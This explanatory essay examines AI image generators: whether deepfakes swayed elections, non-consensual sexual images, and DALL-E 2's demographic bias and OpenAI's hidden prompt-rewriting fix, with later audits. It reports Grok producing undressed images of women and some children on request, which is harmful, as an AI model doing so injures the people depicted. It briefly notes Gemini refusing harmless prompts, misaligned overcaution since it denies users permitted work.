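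Simon and colleagues argue that better fakes would not change much either. People had been able to make convincing fakes with Photoshop for decades, but most propagandists never bothered to. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets. Because reliable news is much more common than misinformation, AI would have to improve the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as that of true content to tip the balance toward misinformation. They concede that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies and may not apply elsewhere.

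*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) restated the argument after the 2024 elections and added evidence on persuasion, which counts of fakes don't measure. One analysis it cites pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had only a small effect on turnout. These experiments tested ordinary political messages rather than AI fakes, but if hundreds of professional ads barely affect a voter, one fake photograph seems unlikely to do much more.

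The sceptics were largely right about 2024. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of two of the biggest falsehoods late in the US campaign, the claims that immigrants were eating pets and that the federal government had mishandled hurricane relief.

### What the sceptics' argument misses

The 2026 midterms weaken the argument about distribution, which is based on the assumptions that fakers have trouble reaching an audience and that the audience is mostly people who went looking for the material. Campaigns can pay to reach voters who never went looking. Simon and Altay also expect reputation to restrain trusted sources, because a news outlet caught faking would lose its readers. But Paxton's campaign released the Talarico video under Paxton's own name.

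The evidence that ads seldom persuade anyone is strong, but it concerns averages, and Etzioni's fear was about a close election. The study with 754 ads per voter did find an effect on turnout that was distinguishable from zero. If a campaign's fakes moved one voter in a thousand from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.2 percentage points. A few races are that close, and no survey could reliably detect so small a shift or trace it to a particular video. So what Etzioni feared remains possible but unproven, and will probably stay that way.

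A different reply is that a fake can do harm without anyone believing it. *Seeing is believing* (2025), an essay on a London School of Economics blog, discusses an AI image of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a rainbow-coloured hijab. People can absorb its message about religion and sexuality without mistaking it for a photograph. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious on purpose, to reduce the risk of legal trouble and damage to their reputations. A voter could also recognise the crayon in the Talarico ad as a joke and still come to think less of Talarico.

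This seems to me the most convincing objection to the sceptics, though it isn't about disinformation. Political cartoonists have long done this, and a cartoon is not disinformation. The Talarico ad is harder to classify because it combined an obvious caricature with a realistic likeness speaking invented words.

### Do people still believe real pictures?

Metz's sentence about doubt can mean either that people *ought* to be sceptical of pictures online or that they *will* stop believing genuine ones. Events have supported the first reading, as Isola's experience with the Pope's coat suggests, but there is much less evidence for the second.

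Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to give up and believe nothing, but he offered no measurement of this. Simon and Altay cite the closest evidence, an analysis that combined studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. On average, people were good at telling true news from false, and when they erred, they more often doubted true stories than believed false ones. Because the analysis covered news in general, it can't show whether image generators have made people more suspicious of photographs.

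In 2024, a video of the British MP Rachael Maskell calling for more migration spread among right-wing users. It looked like a deepfake because her lips seemed out of step with her words and the BBC logo appeared to move. According to Verdict, it was a real speech from 2015 that people were passing off as new. A viewer who had learned to look for signs of AI would have wrongly concluded that the video was fake, and might not have checked the date.

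General doubt also helps politicians who want to disown real evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues accept that the tactic can sometimes work but deny that it depends on AI. In 2017, Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a genuine recording. Simon and colleagues also point out that constant warnings about fakes can themselves reduce trust in accurate news. This makes it harder for reporters like Metz to tell readers about convincing fakes without leading them to think everything is fake.

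### Sexual images

The April 2022 article mentions sexual images only once, when it lists "pornography" among the offensive material that DALL-E 2 might generate. It does not mention pictures of real people made without their consent. This is a serious omission, because the word "deepfake" came from a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos in 2017 with celebrities' faces swapped in. Metz explained the term as "misleading photos and videos".

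None of the sceptics' arguments applies to fake sexual images. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl can humiliate her even if few people see it and all of them know it is fake. The ease of making one matters too, because a classmate who would never have learned Photoshop can type a sentence or upload a photograph. Kapoor and Narayanan count non-consensual images and child sexual abuse material among the real dangers of AI and explicitly leave them out of their argument about elections. Simon and colleagues worry that alarm about misinformation distracts from this harm, which falls mostly on women.

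The best-known case began in the last days of 2025. Users of X, formerly Twitter, found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress women in photographs others had posted. They typed the request under the photograph, and Grok published the altered picture as a reply, where the woman and her followers could see it. Some of the pictures showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and days later said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

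## How biased were DALL-E 2's images, and could OpenAI correct them?

DALL-E 2's bias was severe, and OpenAI knew about much of it before the launch. OpenAI's main correction, in July 2022, changed users' prompts to make some pictures of people more varied, but did not change the network. In The New York Times, Metz wrote one sentence about bias, which he blamed "in part" on training data. His 2023 and 2024 reports on image and video generators do not mention bias, at least in their syndicated versions, which newspapers often shorten.

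### What was known within weeks

In OpenAI's own examples, the prompt "a builder" produced only men and "a flight attendant" only women, Traylor reported for NBC News in *No quick fix*. OpenAI acknowledged in its risk document that the system's outputs "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes", but that wording is mild for results this one-sided.

In May 2022 Wired reported that a member of the red team had tried prompts such as "a photo of an angry man" and got men of colour in all eight pictures. If half of all such pictures showed men of colour, this would happen about once in 256 tries, so the result is hard to attribute to luck. It doesn't give a general rate, though, because red-teamers look for failures. Several red-teamers advised OpenAI to release the system without the ability to generate faces. OpenAI kept that ability and restricted only the sharing of realistic faces.

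OpenAI's Miles Brundage told Vox that nobody had "a great, foolproof answer" to bias and that much of the work at that point was being open with users about it.

### How filtering made it worse

An image generator learns which pictures tend to go with which words. If most photographs captioned "CEO" show men, that prompt will most likely produce a man. Captions can add to the skew because people are more likely to write "female pilot" than "male pilot", so the pictures captioned just "pilot" mostly show men. The prompt "a pilot" doesn't specify a sex, but a picture of a pilot usually has to, so the system defaults to what was common in training, much as it did when it put the moon in the sky.

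Metz was right to write "in part", because OpenAI had added some bias of its own. In June 2022 OpenAI described how it had removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. It set its filters to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant removing harmless pictures too. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the pictures they removed broke no rule.

To see what the filtering did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, its earlier generator, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For "a ceo", the first copy produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that the filters might themselves be biased. Either would make the filters remove more pictures of women.

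OpenAI then counted words in the captions. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined mentions to about 48%. That small a shift hardly explains why female chief executives almost vanished. Perhaps the losses were much heavier among some kinds of pictures, or training exaggerated a small imbalance.

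OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight during training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a collection split evenly between them, which leaves two cats for every dog. Counting each dog twice restores the balance.

Real pictures differ in too many ways for anyone to list, so OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the full collection or the filtered one. A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the full collection got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counted four times. This gave more influence to pictures that resembled the discarded ones. The weights reduced the changes in "woman" and "man" to about 1% each.

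This was good engineering, but OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already tended to show chief executives as men. The company described bias in the original data as a harder problem and left it for later. For DALL-E 3, it loosened the broad filters, partly to keep more pictures of women in the training data, according to that model's system card.

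### The words users didn't type

On 18 July 2022, two days before it began inviting a million people to use DALL-E 2, OpenAI announced a technique to make the system's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

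OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how the technique worked, but users soon guessed. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says", with nothing after it, and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) collected these experiments. If OpenAI's software was adding words to the end of the prompt, they would complete the unfinished sentence and appear on the sign.

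An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. The process, as far as OpenAI has described it, went like this:

1. A user asks for a generic person, such as a firefighter.
2. Software notices that the prompt gives no race or gender.
3. It picks a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population, and adds them to the prompt.
4. DALL-E 2 draws a picture from the longer prompt.

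In the notation of OpenAI's paper, where P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of picture *x* given prompt *y*, let *a* stand for the added words and *w*(*a*) for how often the software picks them. The user now gets pictures with probability

P_new(*x* | *y*) = Σ *w*(*a*) × P(*x* | *y*, *a*)

summed over all the possible additions. The P on the right is the same network as before. It could always draw a female firefighter when a prompt asked for one, and the software now asks for one some of the time. The network's associations with the bare word "firefighter" have not changed, and they return whenever the software fails to step in.

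After OpenAI's change, the pictures became more equal, according to The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*. But Offert and Phan (2022) objected in *A Sign That Spells* that OpenAI had fixed "the user" instead of the model. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University called the change "a sticking plaster" that left the culture behind the training data unchanged. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) makes the related criticism that Fair Diffusion, a later method, can shift the visible proportions without examining how a model represents a generic human.

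Wachter is right about the culture, but no image company could have fixed that by July. Someone who needs a picture of a firefighter benefits from better pictures, however they were produced. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute made the more damaging criticism that OpenAI had worked in secret. Users didn't know which words had produced their pictures, and researchers couldn't tell whether they were measuring the network or the patch.

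### What the correction missed

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) mainly covers Stable Diffusion, which had no such patch. The researchers generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. They used CLIP to match each face to the demographic group whose average it most resembled, based on photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. This method classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of those in the US workforce. It classified every flight attendant as a woman, although women hold only a slight majority of those jobs.

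The errors tended to follow occupational status. White people make up a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs, who earn nearly twice as much, but Stable Diffusion drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. CLIP is itself biased, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of 43 percentage points is too large for that bias alone to explain.

Bianchi and colleagues also tried DALL-E after OpenAI's correction. Its pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features, but other stereotypes remained. An African man stood beside a more run-down house than an American man did. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the woman appeared to be listening to someone else, and the problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde". These are chosen examples without a count, but they fit the mechanism, because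 adding a race and a gender to a prompt does not correct stereotypes about houses or about who leads a meeting.

A larger study found much more bias in how occupations were depicted. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) had DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion make portraits for 146 professions. To avoid assigning a gender or race to people who don't exist, they made another 2,040 pictures from prompts that named both, sorted these into 24 groups by visual similarity, and checked which group each professional portrait most resembled. The table gives the share of portraits that fell into groups associated with the word "woman".

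| Professions, ranked by share of women | Women among US workers | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 6.0% | 32.2% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 21.6% | 54.3% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 56.3% | 83.0% |

DALL-E 2 did worst in every row of the table. In professions where women hold almost half the jobs, only about one in seventeen of its portraits looked like the pictures of women. In the professions with the most Black workers, who hold 22.1% of those jobs, only 4.5% of its portraits fell into groups associated with "Black".

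DALL-E 2 came last even though OpenAI had announced a correction for this kind of prompt months earlier. Luccioni and colleagues used the developer interface and could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts. The correction may have run only on the public website, where it would have produced the variety Bianchi and colleagues saw. In that case, the table shows DALL-E 2's results without the correction. If the correction was also running in the developer interface, it had little effect.

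### DALL-E 3 and Gemini

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI moved the correction into ChatGPT, which already rewrote users' requests. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes how the system turned "generate a banana" into a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background before drawing anything. The same kind of rewriting can specify a person's race when the user hasn't.

By default, DALL-E 3 drew people who were disproportionately white, female and young. OpenAI scored several set-ups on how closely they followed its idea of good behaviour. ChatGPT's original instructions scored 60.8 and improved instructions scored 64.0. Adding a second language model, which revised the prompt again, raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version instead of the highest-scoring one, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

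Rewriting also caused new errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

Google had a much more public failure in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot showed some Black and Asian people in response to requests for German soldiers of the Nazi era. It made similar errors with America's founding fathers. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

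Google did not describe the tuning in detail, but a rule like OpenAI's from 2022 would fail in the same way. "A German soldier in 1943" does not mention race, so a simple check would treat the prompt as underspecified, although almost any reader would infer the soldier's race from the date and country. OpenAI's filter had made a similar mistake with the pig and the sheep. A language model should do better because it can take the date into account, but only if its instructions allow it to.

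### Are newer systems less biased?

Image generators have improved more on gender bias than on racial bias. *BAFIS* (2026) tested several generators with English and German prompts and used software to classify the faces. DALL-E 3 produced men and women equally often, whereas DALL-E 2's results were far from equal. But every system favoured white faces, and more so with German prompts. For FLUX.1-dev, an open model, the white share was 87% with English prompts and 94% with German ones. A correction tested only in English may therefore work less well in other languages.

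*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with GPT-image-1, an OpenAI model. Across all the models, white people made up 56.3% of the pictures for jobs that skew male and 62.0% for jobs that skew female. The latest Stable Diffusion model tested was less biased on average than its predecessors, but its results varied more with the wording of the prompt. Audits that use a single wording, as this one did for GPT-image-1, may therefore be misleading.

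Some recent work examines biases other than those involving race and gender. OpenAI acknowledged that DALL-E 3 tended to draw conventionally attractive people. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion, collected 51,300 images from 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

### Which mix of people would be right?

*Newer Is Not Fairer* concludes that no model it tested was racially diverse "by any reasonable measure". Yet the audit's averages are close to the non-Hispanic white share of the US population, which was about 58% in the 2020 census. Those averages may hide large differences between models, and a result that looks fair by US statistics can still be badly skewed compared with the world's population.

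Much of the early evidence doesn't depend on this choice of benchmark. If 99% of the software developers in the pictures are white, the pictures don't match the American workforce, the world's population or an even split. Offert and Phan would reply that the model accurately reproduces the whiteness of Western visual culture, so it is not making a statistical error. That may be true of the pictures online, but people who ask for a picture of a software developer seldom want a representative sample of what is online.

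The choice matters more once a system improves. An even split between men and women, like DALL-E 3's, counts as success if the aim is equality. But in the most male-dominated fifth of the professions Luccioni and colleagues studied, it would show nearly seven times the real share of women. A school might want such images in a careers brochure, but a newspaper would not want them for an article about the lack of women in those professions.

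In 2022, OpenAI chose the world's population as the standard for the mix of people in DALL-E 2's images. This avoids treating the United States as the norm, but it suits few places. Someone in Lagos or Seoul who asks for a picture of a lawyer probably has a local one in mind. OpenAI admitted that DALL-E 3's mix might not match the population of "any" specific culture or region.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) uses prompts that aim for a stated demographic target. Stating the target would at least answer Aitken's complaint about secrecy, and OpenAI has also said it wants to help users customise their results. But many people will never change such a setting, so the company still has to choose a default. That choice may also affect later systems, because developers can reuse generated images as training data and pass on any imbalance.
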